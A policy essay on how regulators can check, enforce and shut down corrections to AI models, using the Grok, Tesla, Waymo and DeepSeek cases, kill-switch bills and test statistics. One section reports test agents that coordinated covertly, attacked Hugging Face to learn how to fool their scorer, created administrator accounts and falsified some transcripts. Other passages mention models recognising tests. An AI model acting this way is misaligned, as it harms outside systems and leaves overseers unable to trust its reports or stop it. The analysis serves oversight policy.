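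A good result on a hosted service is also weak evidence of how the weights behave on their own. If the provider later published them, anyone could run the model without the classifier that had produced the result. For an open release, the order would need a harder test, such as checking that the model still cannot give the instructions after 10,000 steps of further training on related texts.

A general duty stays relevant as methods change and covers routes to the gas that the regulator did not foresee. Bogen and colleagues favour such a standard. They want judges and regulators to expect reasonable best efforts, and not to seek massive fines if a model's answers still resemble what the company tried to remove. Several of them worked for Google DeepMind or Microsoft, which would benefit from this leniency. But the group also included law professors, and the experiments on unlearning support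 its view that perfect results are unrealistic.

But a general duty is as vague as the order to make a homework chatbot "safe for young people". The provider could add one line to the system prompt, and the regulator might then spend years in court arguing that this was not enough while the chatbot kept giving out the instructions.

A combined order would avoid some of these problems. It could require a crude block within three days and a better remedy within 30 days, with limits on both harmful answers and wrongful refusals. It could also include a general duty, which would cover anything the tests missed.

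Setting the limits would still be hard. A classifier like the one in the earlier table could not meet both of the limits suggested here, because it must refuse 1 in 20 harmless requests to let through only 1 in 1,000 harmful ones. The regulator could set provisional limits and tighten them once the provider had reported what its best remedy could achieve, but the provider would have a reason to understate how well the remedy works.

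## Checking that a correction was made and that it lasts

Suppose the provider of the chatbot that explained how to make a toxic gas reports that it has obeyed the regulator's order. It says the chatbot now gives usable instructions for fewer than 1 in 1,000 test requests. The regulator still has to confirm that the remedy exists, that it works, that users get the same model the testers examined, and that later updates do not undo it, because even an honest provider can be wrong about any of these points.

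### How many tests it takes

Let p be the share of requests on which the model fails. If the tests are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n tests is (1 − p)^n. The regulator can rule out any failure rate that would produce such a clean result less than 5% of the time. Setting the chance at 0.05 and solving for p gives the upper bound:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

After 3,000 tests without a failure, the regulator can be 95% confident that the chatbot fails on fewer than 1 in 1,000 requests. To show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, the regulator needs about 30,000 tests without a failure. It needs more tests if the chatbot fails occasionally.

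| Failures seen | 95% upper bound | Tests needed to show under 1 in 1,000 | Tests needed to show under 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 3,000 | 30,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 4,700 | 47,000 |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 6,300 | 63,000 |
| 5 | 10.5/n | 10,500 | 105,000 |

The regulator has to set the number of tests and the number of permitted failures in advance. Otherwise the provider could keep requesting new rounds of tests until the model passed one.

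A good remedy can also easily fail a short test. If the limit is one failure in 10,000 requests, a model that fails once in 20,000 has only a 22% chance of getting through 30,000 tests without a failure. Allowing five failures in 105,000 tests raises its chance of passing to about 57%.

Software can send 30,000 requests with little effort, but somebody has to judge the answers, which would take 500 hours at a minute each. A second model can do the grading, but it will make mistakes. If it misses one failure in ten, the regulator needs about 33,300 clean results instead of 30,000.

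### What clean tests can miss

The 3/n rule covers only requests like the ones in the test. Suppose 1% of requests about the gas come late in a long conversation, and the model fails on half of those. It then fails on 1 in 200 of all requests about the gas, but 30,000 single-question tests would find none of these failures. Repeating questions does not help much. If testers ask 300 questions 100 times each, they learn a lot about those 300, but the bound on the failure rate for new questions is closer to 1 in 100 than to 1 in 10,000.

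Tests drawn from real traffic would be more representative, but if only 1 request in 10,000 is harmful, a random sample of 30,000 would contain about three harmful requests. The regulator could ask the provider to pick out harmful requests with its classifier, but the sample would then leave out those the classifier misses.

People who want the recipe also try different approaches until one works, rather than choosing their wording at random. Once somebody posts a bypass on a forum, the measured failure rate no longer applies. Skilled testers can look for bypasses the same way. Finding one shows that the remedy is incomplete, but finding none doesn't give a failure rate, because the result depends on how good the testers were and how long they tried.

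The test result also goes out of date. If a faulty update stays live for 30 days and the regulator tests on one randomly chosen day in every 90, it will miss the fault about two times in three.

### Products that recognise a test

Volkswagen built diesel cars with software that detected official emissions tests from signals such as steering, speed and air pressure. The pollution controls worked fully only during the tests. In 2014 researchers at West Virginia University published measurements from ordinary roads, where one Volkswagen model emitted up to 35 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides.

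Volkswagen blamed technical problems, and that December it began recalling about 500,000 American cars for a software update. California's air regulator tested updated cars in the laboratory and on the road, and found only a limited benefit. American regulators then made clear that they would not approve the company's 2016 diesel models until it explained the difference between the laboratory and road results. In September 2015 Volkswagen admitted the deception, which affected about 11 million cars worldwide. Regulators exposed the fraud by checking the remedy and threatening to withhold an approval that the company needed.

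An AI provider could recognise a regulator's accounts or questions and send them to a safer model than the one other users get. A model can also behave differently under test without anyone at the company intending it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use.

Testers can make their tests harder to recognize by using ordinary accounts and realistic tasks. The European Commission's power to have logging switched off during its tests also helps, but without a record, the provider may find it harder to show that a tester made a mistake.

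### What each kind of access can establish

| Access | What it can establish | What it leaves uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | How the service answers the testers today | The cause of a change, and whether other users get the same service |
| Internal logs | When the change took effect, which routes it covered and what happened in real use | Anything the company did not record, or altered |
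| Weights | How the model behaves without its filters, and whether further training restores what the provider removed | Whether users reach this copy |
| Staff interviews | Who made the change, what they knew and what they left out | Whether the staff are mistaken or hiding something |

Anyone can test the public interface without the provider's permission, and others can repeat the test. But if the chatbot stops explaining the gas, an outside tester cannot tell whether the provider retrained the model or merely blocked a keyword. The difference matters if the provider later publishes the weights, because a keyword block would not be part of them.

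Testers who have the weights can remove the classifier and try to retrain the model, as Deeb and Roger did. The AI Office can demand access to the weights. But more access for the regulator does not necessarily give anyone else better evidence. CAISI, for example, has not published its tests of Fable 5's safeguards.

Interviews take little time and can save a lot of testing. An engineer asked how requests enter the system might mention that a phone app bypasses the new filter, a fact outside testers could take weeks to discover. But staff may fear for their jobs, so the regulator should check their accounts against the logs. Logs contain private conversations, but a regulator that only needs to count failures can often work with samples from which the provider has removed names.

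### Whether users get the tested model

A provider could show testers the repaired model and give users another. Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, studied a commercial version of this problem. A provider advertises a model with, for example, 70 billion weights, but answers some requests with another, such as a smaller model from the same family with 8 billion. This may happen by accident. The auditor sees only the answers and has to decide whether they come from the advertised model. A good test rarely flags an honest provider, rarely misses a substitution, and keeps working when the provider tries to evade it.

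Cai and colleagues found that tests based only on text were poor at detecting small changes to a model. Providers could also evade these tests by substituting another model at random, or by recognising test questions and sending them to the real model. Comparing the probabilities that a model assigns to each possible next token works better, but many providers do not reveal those probabilities.

*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) describes how an auditor with a copy of the correct model can check whether a service is running it. For each question, the auditor generates many answers with the copy, scores them along with the service's answer, and notes where the service's answer ranks. Over many questions, these ranks should be spread evenly if the service runs the same model, and they tend to bunch together if it runs a different one. The paper tests the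 method on fine-tuned models as well as complete replacements. The tests on fine-tuned models are useful to a regulator because a model may be nearly identical before and after a repair.

Honest providers use different system prompts and settings, which also change the answers and make it harder to detect a substituted model. *API-TAIL* (2026) tests for individual answers that remain unusual for the advertised model across such settings. Its false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% on each of 26 honest services. When another model wrote 10% of the answers, the test had at least a 69% chance of detecting the substitution in 13 of the 16 settings tested. Competing methods that had to tolerate the same range of provider settings could not detect it with 200 requests.

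That is considerable progress, but it is not enough to prove that a particular service cheated. Suppose a regulator tests 100 services, five of which cheat, and the test has a 69% detection rate and a 6.9% false-alarm rate. The regulator would catch three or four of the cheats and wrongly flag six or seven honest services. A positive result would justify asking for logs or weights, but would hardly justify a fine.

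Substituting one model for another can also be part of a remedy, as it is for Fable 5's blocked requests. A regulator therefore needs to know which models are allowed to answer which requests before it can call a substitution improper.

### Proof from chips and cryptography

Attestation gives more direct evidence of which model is running. The regulator first records a hash of the version it tested. A hash is a short code calculated from the model's files, and it changes if even one weight changes. When the provider loads a model, a protected part of the chip calculates the hash again and signs it with a key the chip's manufacturer put there. The regulator can then compare the two hashes.

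Apple has used this technique for some of its AI features since 2024, and an iPhone sends a request only to servers whose software appears in a public log. But in October 2025 academic researchers showed that someone with physical access to a server could use equipment costing under $1,000 to extract signing keys from Intel and AMD systems and then forge attestations, including for AI work on Nvidia chips. Attestation usually protects a customer against an intruder or a dishonest cloud company. A regulator has a harder problem, because the provider it is checking may own the machines. Inspections and seals on the servers would help.

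A cryptographic proof does not require trusting the chip. The provider commits to a set of weights in advance and later proves mathematically that a particular answer came from them, without revealing the weights. But these proofs are slow to produce. In 2024, Haochen Sun and colleagues needed up to 15 minutes to make one for a model with 13 billion weights, and frontier models are much larger.

A regulator could ask for proofs of only a few answers, chosen at random after the provider has given them. If the provider used the wrong model for 10% of requests, 30 checks would have about a 96% chance of catching it (1 − 0.9^30). They would be much less useful against a provider that used the wrong model once in 10,000 requests.

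Both techniques establish which program ran, but that program may be bad. Volkswagen's cars would have passed either one, because they were all running the software that Volkswagen had installed. A regulator also needs to check the system prompt and classifiers, since a provider could change the service completely without modifying the weights.

### Grok's sexualised images

In late 2025 and early 2026, users of the social network X asked its chatbot Grok to undress people in photographs, including children. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) reports at least 23,000 sexual images of children, a figure the Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated from a sample.

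Several authorities acted in January. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, and California's attorney general demanded that its developer, xAI, stop producing the images. The British communications regulator Ofcom opened an investigation into X that could lead to a fine of £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). The European Commission opened its own case under the Digital Services Act.

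X first restricted Grok's image generation on the network to paying subscribers. In mid-January it said it had stopped all users, including subscribers, from using Grok on X to edit photos of real people to put them in revealing clothing. It also promised to block the generation of such images in countries where they are illegal.

Journalists then tested whether the fix worked, as a regulator would have to do. The Guardian used Grok's stand-alone app to turn photos of clothed women into videos of them stripping to bikinis, and was able to post the results on X. Reuters reporters uploaded photos of themselves and colleagues, and in many cases told Grok that the person had not consented. Grok produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 requests in mid-January and for 29 of 43 in late January. The rate fell from 82% to 67%, but with so few requests the difference could be due to chance. The reporters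 also chose their own prompts, so the figures do not measure how often Grok failed for ordinary users, but the fault was still easy to reproduce two weeks after X announced its fix.

Vergnolle notes that Grok comes in three variants, which helps explain how a restriction on one route can leave another open. The Digital Services Act requires X to assess its risks every year, but none of its three reports assessed Grok, so they would not have helped a regulator find the gap. One report classed the spread of child abuse images as a "low risk item".

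In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that an investigation had found explicit images still on Grok's platform. These images are weaker evidence about the model, since Grok may have made them before the fix. Removing old images and preventing new ones are separate corrections, and each needs its own check.

In July, the British MP Jess Asato asked the High Court to make xAI build permanent safeguards into Grok, according to *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok* (Stanciuc, 2026). If she wins, the court will need a way to check whether the safeguards survive each new version, possibly through regular reports. Ofcom (2026) announced in October that X had submitted its first quarterly report on how it handles complaints about suspected hate and terror content. The News International's *UK media watchdog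 warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) says X had become faster but Ofcom still had serious concerns, so speed alone was not enough to show that the problem was fixed.

Ofcom was still giving updates on its Grok investigation that month. The Commission's case was undecided on December 3, more than ten months after it began. A separate EU ban on AI "nudification" tools took effect that week. Vergnolle doubts that new rules are the best answer when authorities have yet to enforce the old ones. That doubt is reasonable, but a specific ban gives the Commission a clearer rule to enforce than a general duty to reduce risks.

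### Recalls of driving software

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can open a formal investigation, called a recall query, into whether a remedy worked. It has done so for two companies whose cars drive partly or wholly by machine-learning software.

In December 2023 Tesla recalled about 2 million cars because drivers could too easily misuse Autopilot, which steers and controls speed but needs a driver's attention. The remedy was a software update that, among other changes, made the attention checks stricter and suspended Autopilot for a week after repeated lapses. *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026), which Tesla filed with NHTSA, lists 98.8% of the cars as remedied. In ordinary recalls, owners typically brought in about two thirds of the cars.

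The high rate shows that the update reached the cars, but not whether it worked. In April 2024, NHTSA opened a query after crashes involving updated cars (*Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness*, 2024). NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) lists 20 such crashes. In nine, the car hit something in its path. In six, it lost grip or spun. In the other five, the driver had accidentally switched off the steering function while cruise control stayed on.

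NHTSA could not tell from twenty crashes whether the update made driving safer, because even a good update would not prevent every crash. It therefore asked Tesla for the date each car installed the update, the weekly mileage with and without it, and the number of warnings. These figures were available only from Tesla's logs.

NHTSA's own tests gave more direct evidence, finding no difference in how the warnings began before and after the update when the cabin camera was covered. Another part of the remedy, a simpler way to switch Autopilot on, was off by default, and drivers could turn it on or off even while driving. Under the heading "Remedy Permanence", NHTSA noted that Tesla had since changed the sensitivity of one attention check. An AI provider could similarly install a strict classifier for a regulator's test, then loosen it a month later when users complained about refusals.

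Installing a correction is easier with Waymo's robotaxis, because the company owns the cars. According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with NHTSA, some cars stopped for a school bus and then set off again while its lights were flashing or its stop arm was out. A long-standing software feature meant to avoid obstructing buses began causing this fault only after an August 2025 update improved how the cars predicted what other road users would do.

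Waymo updated all 3,067 cars between November 5 and 17 and filed the recall in December. The Washington Times reported that Austin's school district had counted 19 violations by November 20, five of them after Waymo told the district that the software was fixed. Some of the five may have involved cars still waiting for the update. On November 24, NHTSA emailed Waymo to ask whether it would stop driving at school pick-up and drop-off times, as the district wanted (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Waymo declined because it considered the fix sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

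A later incident had a different cause. On January 12, 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped correctly for a school bus and sent a query to a remote worker in Michigan about whether the bus had active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past while children were boarding. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) also reports that five other vehicles passed the bus. A test of the driving software alone would not have found this fault, because the wrong answer came from the worker.

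On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo said the fix was complete. That alone doesn't show whether the fix worked, because the periods before and after it differ in length. For example, if eight incidents happened in the two months before a fix and twelve in the four months after it, most happened after the fix even though the monthly rate fell by a quarter.

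Waymo says it has had no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), which also notes that NHTSA keeps the total number of incidents confidential. Citations are an imperfect measure because someone has to record the car and the police or school district has to act, and because schools close for the summer. The best measure would be the share of encounters with stopped school buses in which a Waymo car drove past the bus, before and after the update. Waymo's logs could provide the number of encounters, and bus cameras could provide an independent check on the violations.

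In late November, Waymo issued two more recalls covering all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles. One concerned cars that entered closed freeway lanes, and the other concerned cars that did not stay stopped when police signalled by hand, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). The second fault resembles the one with school buses, since in both the car moves when it should wait, but a test that used only school buses would have missed it. A regulator could require a company to repeat the original tests before every major update and to add tests for similar situations that the original remedy was not designed for.

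## Shutting a model down when copies are running in many places

Waymo could install its school bus fix on every car in under two weeks because it owned them all. A language model may run simultaneously on its provider's machines, in several clouds, inside other firms' products and on private computers. To shut it down completely, a public body has to get whoever controls each copy to stop it.

| Type of deployment | Who must act, in order | What may keep running |
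|---|---|---|
| Hosted by the provider | The provider closes access, then stops the program on its own machines | Copies for internal use and testing |
| Resold through clouds and other products | The provider tells the clouds; the clouds stop their copies; the firms behind the products switch models or close the feature | Copies at a cloud that acts late; customers' own fine-tuned versions |
| Released weights | The developer stops publishing; hosting sites remove the files; large users and computing companies stop running them | Private copies |
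| Agents already at work | The operator stops new tasks and cancels the agents' passwords; the provider stops the model; the operator looks for what the agents left behind | Programs the agents started and accounts they opened |

### Hosted and resold models

A provider can close public access to a hosted model without stopping it. In June 2026, Anthropic cut off users of Fable 5 within five hours, but the order left its American staff free to run the model internally. That made sense for an order about foreign access. It would be inadequate for an agent that attacks other companies' computers, because the agent can do damage from inside the provider's network. An order therefore has to specify whether it covers internal and test copies.

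A provider can shut a model down without deleting its weights. Investigators may need the weights to work out what went wrong, and the provider needs them to restore the service if the order was a mistake. The provider has to guard the saved weights against theft.

A model sold through a cloud company may run on machines its developer cannot access. Amazon, for example, keeps the models it resells in accounts closed to their developers. A developer that receives a shutdown order has to ask Amazon to carry out part of it, and Amazon's duty to do so comes from its contract with the developer. A regulator that needs a fast shutdown would do better to address the order to both companies, if it has authority over both.

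Other firms may be involved further down the supply chain. A hospital might use dictation software whose maker accesses the model through a cloud provider, and the hospital may not know which model it is. Some software switches automatically to another model when the first stops responding. This keeps the dictation working, but the hospital may not have tested the substitute.

### What can still be done about released weights

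The image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 shows how little a takedown can achieve. In December 2023, the Stanford Internet Observatory reported more than 1,000 confirmed images of child sexual abuse in the dataset from which the model's training images came. It recommended that, where feasible, people stop distributing versions of the model without safeguards. Runway, the company that had published the model, removed it from Hugging Face in August 2024 without giving a public reason. Volunteers put a copy on the same site, and the removal did not affect copies people already had.

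A regulator could order hosting sites to remove such copies as well. The sites can search for identical files, but a compressed or slightly retrained copy will not match. People can also move the files to a site abroad, or to a file-sharing network that has no operator to receive an order.

Large organisations are easier to reach. *The US has banned DeepSeek from federal agencies* (Mehrotra, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the US Department of Homeland Security removed DeepSeek from federal civilian systems, including apps built on its AI. A government can do this without the developer's help because it controls its own systems. But it needs to find out which apps contain the model, which may depend on what its suppliers disclose.

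Cloud companies could refuse to run the largest open models. A model with a trillion weights takes up about 500 gigabytes even when compressed to four bits per weight, far more than an ordinary computer's memory, so many users rent machines to run it. But cloud companies would have to examine customers' private files to find the model, and customers could disguise it. Refusal also wouldn't stop people from running small models on their own laptops.

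The developer can also publish a corrected successor, but someone who wants the old model's harmful ability has every reason not to switch.

Together, these measures may stop most copies but prevent little of the harm. For example, if cloud providers and large organisations run 8,000 of 10,000 copies, but those 8,000 cause only a tenth of the harm, shutting them all down would leave 90% of the harm. The measures are much more useful against a fault that hurts the users themselves, such as bad medical advice, because those users want the repair. They are less useful against deliberate misuse, because nobody can force a private copy to update, or even detect one that never connects to the internet.

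### Whether this justifies control before release

Some people conclude that the public needs control before a developer releases a model's weights, through compulsory tests or a period of hosted access only. Suppose a new model has a 2% chance of a serious fault that does 1,000 units of harm a day. If the provider hosts the model and stops it after 10 days, the expected harm is 200 units (0.02 × 1,000 × 10). If the weights are public and people use them for two years, the expected harm is 14,600 units. Open release would have to bring at least 14,400 units more benefit than hosting to be worthwhile.

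Defenders of open models reply that much of this harm would occur anyway, because people could use another open model or a search engine. If 90% of the harm would occur anyway, open release adds only 1,440 units, which the benefits might easily exceed. Open models help research and privacy, and they also protect users against a mistaken or political shutdown. A company running a downloaded model in June 2026 would have kept working when Fable 5 became unavailable.

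In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the US Commerce Department, found too little evidence to justify restricting open weights. It left open the possibility of later restrictions and recommended that the government monitor the risks. Its finding is now dated, at least for hacking, because open models such as Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro have since become much more capable at it.

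The added-risk argument is strong for a model that only matches what people can already download, but weak for the first open model with a new dangerous ability, because no equivalent exists yet. Each such release also makes the next one look harmless by comparison. It would therefore be reasonable to focus checks before release on models that may have abilities beyond those of existing ones, although somebody would have to test a model to know whether it does.

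National control is also limited because a European or American rule on release might not stop DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.AI, which publish open models from China.

### Italy's order against DeepSeek

Italy's privacy regulator, the Garante, ran into this problem even with a hosted service. On January 28, 2025, it asked the two Chinese companies behind the DeepSeek chatbot how they used Italians' data. They replied the next day that they had not entered the Italian market and did not plan to, that they had removed their app from Italian app stores, and that the GDPR did not apply to them.

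The Garante rejected the legal argument on January 30. The GDPR covers a company outside the EU if it offers a service to people inside it, and the regulator's staff had found that DeepSeek's website still worked in Italy. Garante privacy's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025) ordered the companies to immediately stop processing the data of people in Italy. The Garante also found that the companies stored the data in China without the required safeguards and had appointed no representative in the EU. They could face fines and criminal penalties if they disobeyed the order.

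The order added little to what the companies had already done. The app had left the stores before the Garante acted. According to Longo, in *Deepseek, here's how the Privacy Guarantor wants to block it (for real)*, people who had installed the app could go on using it, and the website stayed open. The Garante then wrote to an association of internet providers to point out the violation, but the largest providers were not members. It could not require providers to block the site, because Italian law gave it no such power over privacy violations, although laws on copyright and illegal betting do require providers to block sites.

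On December 10, 2025, more than ten months after the order, officials at Italy's competition and consumer authority (AGCM) were still getting answers from DeepSeek's web chat. The authority had opened its own case because DeepSeek did not warn users clearly enough that its answers might be false. DeepSeek attended a hearing and offered commitments to add permanent warnings in Italian, translate its terms of use fully into Italian, and work on its models to reduce false answers (AGCM, 2025). It would do this within 90 days, and the commitments would have no end date.

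DeepSeek had no offices outside China, so neither regulator had much to seize. It probably responded differently to them largely because their demands differed. Translating a page takes little effort, whereas obeying the Garante would have meant giving up Italian users. Regulators with little hold over a foreign company may therefore still get easy corrections from it, but not a shutdown.

Even a complete block of the website would have left DeepSeek's open models available. An Italian firm can run one on its own servers without sending data to China, which would address much of the Garante's concern. But if the fault were in the model's answers, those copies would have it too.

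### Agents already at work

An agent may have already changed other systems by the time someone stops it. Suppose an agent is moving 10,000 patient records between two hospital systems, and the provider cuts off its model after 6,000. The hospital's records are now split between the two systems, and any automatic jobs the agent set up will keep running. For a minor fault, it may be safer to let the agent finish its current task. If the agent is attacking something, the operator should cancel its access at once, even if that leaves a task half-finished.

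On July 8, 2026, OpenAI began a hacking test with tens of thousands of agents, each of which was supposed to work alone. METR, which evaluates AI models, later investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), about 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of these joined an attack on Hugging Face that began on July 11. OpenAI did not know at the time that its agents were attacking anything. The attack seems to have been aimed mainly at finding out how the test's automatic scorer worked, so that the agents could fool it.

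The agents took less than 13 hours to go from running commands on one part of Hugging Face's system to having wide administrative access, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. The attack wound down after many of the agents' runs ended on July 12. Wijk and colleagues do not know why so many ended then, but OpenAI cannot have stopped them in response to the attack because it was still unaware of it.

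OpenAI had missed earlier signs. In late May, one of its teams saw agents leaving messages and reaching the internet against the rules. The leaders who handled a related security incident on July 5 did not know about the message board or understand its importance, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). They had the damaged system rebuilt, and the tests resumed. OpenAI had software that monitors models' written reasoning but was not running it on these tests. The company estimates that the software's current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in.

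Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16. OpenAI contacted it the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On July 19 an alert about unusual activity inside OpenAI led to an investigation, and on July 20 the company linked the attack to its own agents. The California Attorney General instead writes in his complaint that OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control from Hugging Face. In both accounts, Hugging Face discovered the attack before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible.

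Shutting down the models then took several more days:

| Date | What happened at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| July 20 | Staff blocked the hacking test from running |
| July 23 | Staff had reported that all work with the main model's family was shut down |
| July 25 | The company stopped all training and use of the main model and models derived from it |
| July 29 | Staff had found another version from the same family and shut it down |

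An order to a provider works only if the provider knows what is running and can stop it. OpenAI was working on its own systems and had strong reasons to act quickly, but if a regulator had ordered it on July 12 to stop the attack, nobody at the company would have known which agents to stop. Asked by a regulator on July 23 whether the whole family was off, the company could have given the wrong answer in good faith.

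A provider also has to remove what the agents left behind. OpenAI's staff removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created. On July 19, agents running on a different internal model had used material left by earlier agents to regain administrator access, so switching off the first model alone would not have ended the danger. Records of what agents did may also be unreliable. Agents made small falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated.

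The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and received more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, but did not examine how the company responded, so the shutdown dates come from OpenAI alone. The dates are fairly credible because they do not make the company look good. Anthropic and Meta have said that their models also hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

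OpenAI now expects staff who receive one of the most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. It eventually aims to make shutdown fully automatic for severe problems. No regulator could investigate and issue an order in 30 minutes. For fast-moving agents, a public body can do more by requiring providers to have such a procedure, and testing it, than by waiting to order a shutdown itself.

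### Means of stopping built in beforehand

EU financial rules have imposed a similar requirement since 2018. Firms that trade by algorithm must have a "kill functionality" that can immediately cancel any or all of their outstanding orders on every exchange they use. They must also be able to identify the algorithm and the trader, desk or client behind each order. The function cannot reverse completed trades, just as stopping an AI agent does not undo what it has already done.

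A failure at the American broker Knight Capital in 2012 shows why identification matters. Staff had failed to copy new software to one of eight servers, and the old code there began sending millions of unwanted orders. While trying to fix this, they removed the new software from the seven working servers, which made the problem worse. Knight lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes.

A permit gives a regulator another way to stop a system. On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. On October 24, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars with immediate effect and accused the company of misrepresenting the cars' safety. Two days later, Cruise halted its driverless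 cars in the rest of the country.

Because Cruise needed a permit, the department could act without first winning a court case or designing a repair. Cruise had to satisfy the department before its cars could return. American providers generally need no such permit to offer a chatbot. The accident also shows that automatic stopping can cause harm. Pulling over is usually the safe thing for a car to do, but in this case it added to the woman's injuries.

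California has since added a more limited measure that lets officials clear a few streets without stopping a company's whole fleet. Under a 2024 law, Assembly Bill 1777, emergency officials can send a driverless car company an electronic message that marks out an area, such as the streets around a fire. From July 2026, the company must direct its cars to leave or avoid the area within two minutes. The equivalent for an AI model would be an order to switch off one tool or one kind of use, which the provider would have to prepare for in advance.

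Under California's Senate Bill 1047, a developer could not have begun training a very large AI model without the ability to shut it down fully and promptly. The requirement covered training, the model itself and versions derived from it, but only those under the developer's control, so a developer that released a model's weights would not have had to shut down copies run by others. The bill would also have required operators of large computing clusters to be able to cut off customers who trained or ran such models there. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, objecting that it singled out the largest models whether or not people used them in risky settings. SB 53, which he signed a year later, does not include a shutdown requirement.

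In July 2026, the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives. The bill would require the largest AI companies to keep the technical ability to stop a model, end access to it or suspend particular accounts. After a serious incident, the Department of Homeland Security could order a company to do so. The company would have to preserve the weights, notify users where practicable and confirm that it had obeyed the order, and the department would have to verify that it had. Defying an order could cost a company up to $20 million a day.

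Rep. Ted Lieu argues that the government had to improvise with a trade law in June because it had no option between doing nothing and a worldwide shutdown. His bill would partly fill that gap by having officials consider milder steps, such as slowing a model down or disabling one ability. According to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), the bill addresses the problems behind both the Fable 5 shutdown and the Hugging Face attack.

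The text does not clearly cover either case. Homeland Security could give an order only after an incident such as a loss of control, at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage. Amazon's discovery of a way around Fable 5's safeguards was none of these. The definition of an incident also excludes "red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI's agents were taking a test when they attacked Hugging Face. The government could argue that an attack on another company's servers falls outside any test, but with a clearer definition it would not have to argue this during an emergency.

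The duty to keep a working off switch is more useful, because it would apply before any incident. It would cover only companies that earn at least $500 million a year from the technology and offer it to others, which would leave out many developers of open models.

### Continuity for people who depend on the model

A shutdown can harm users who have done nothing wrong. Suppose an immediate shutdown would do 5,000 units of harm at hospitals that rely on a model, and a week's notice would reduce this to 500. If the faulty model does 1,000 units of harm a day, waiting a week would prevent 4,500 units of harm but allow 7,000, so the regulator should shut it down at once. If it does 100 a day, waiting would allow only 700, and giving notice is better.

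The regulator can also treat users differently. It could close a model to the public immediately but give hospitals a week to switch, provided the hospitals' use is not the source of the danger. The June 26 clearance of Mythos 5 for listed organisations showed that a provider can keep a model running for some customers but not others.

Hospitals and firms that rely on a model need a replacement when it is shut down. The Kill Switch Act would have officials consider moving essential work to a backup or an earlier version of the model, and weigh the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure. An earlier version is convenient because it behaves similarly, but it may have the same fault. A model from another company is less likely to share the fault, though it may need different instructions and new tests. If thousands of customers move to that company on the same night, it may run short of computing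 power.

Some users depend on a particular model, and a backup cannot replace it for them. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT in August 2025, many people protested that they had lost a companion, and the company restored the old model for paying users within days. A regulator that closes a companion chatbot should expect some users to be distressed and could require the provider to warn them and let them save their conversations.

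The R Street Institute, an American think tank that favours limited government, argues that the June shutdown was a warning to other countries that relying on American platforms is a strategic liability. Running an open model on one's own servers is a sensible response to that risk, but if the model later proves dangerous, a regulator will have to persuade or order each organisation separately to stop using it.

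Advance planning makes a shutdown less disruptive without putting copies beyond the authorities' reach. Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has required banks and other financial firms to keep tested exit plans for technology suppliers that support their critical functions. A hospital could test a similar plan by switching off its main model for an hour on a quiet day and checking whether staff can work with the backup.

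## Limits and safeguards on the power to correct

An official with the power to shut down dangerous models could also shut down a harmless one, whether by mistake, to punish a company or silence its model, or because a competitor complained. An attacker might also take over the shutdown mechanism.

### How the power can go wrong

In May 2011, during an outbreak of E. coli that killed about 50 people, health officials in Hamburg blamed Spanish cucumbers. Within days, further tests showed that the cucumbers carried a different strain, and investigators later traced the outbreak to sprouted seeds. Spanish exporters put their losses at about €200 million a week. Officials dealing with a faulty model may have equally poor early evidence. But if the cucumbers had been the source, waiting for certainty would have led to more deaths. The case supports acting early, as long as officials keep testing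 and withdraw the measure if the evidence no longer supports it.

Competitors are another source of error, because they have both the skill to find a rival's faults and a reason to exaggerate them. Amazon, which reported the way around Fable 5's safeguards, develops its own models. It is also a large investor in Anthropic, and nobody has shown that it meant to harm the company. Competitors provide some of the best evidence available, so instead of ignoring their reports, public institutions can have a neutral tester repeat the finding and run the same test on the complainant's models.

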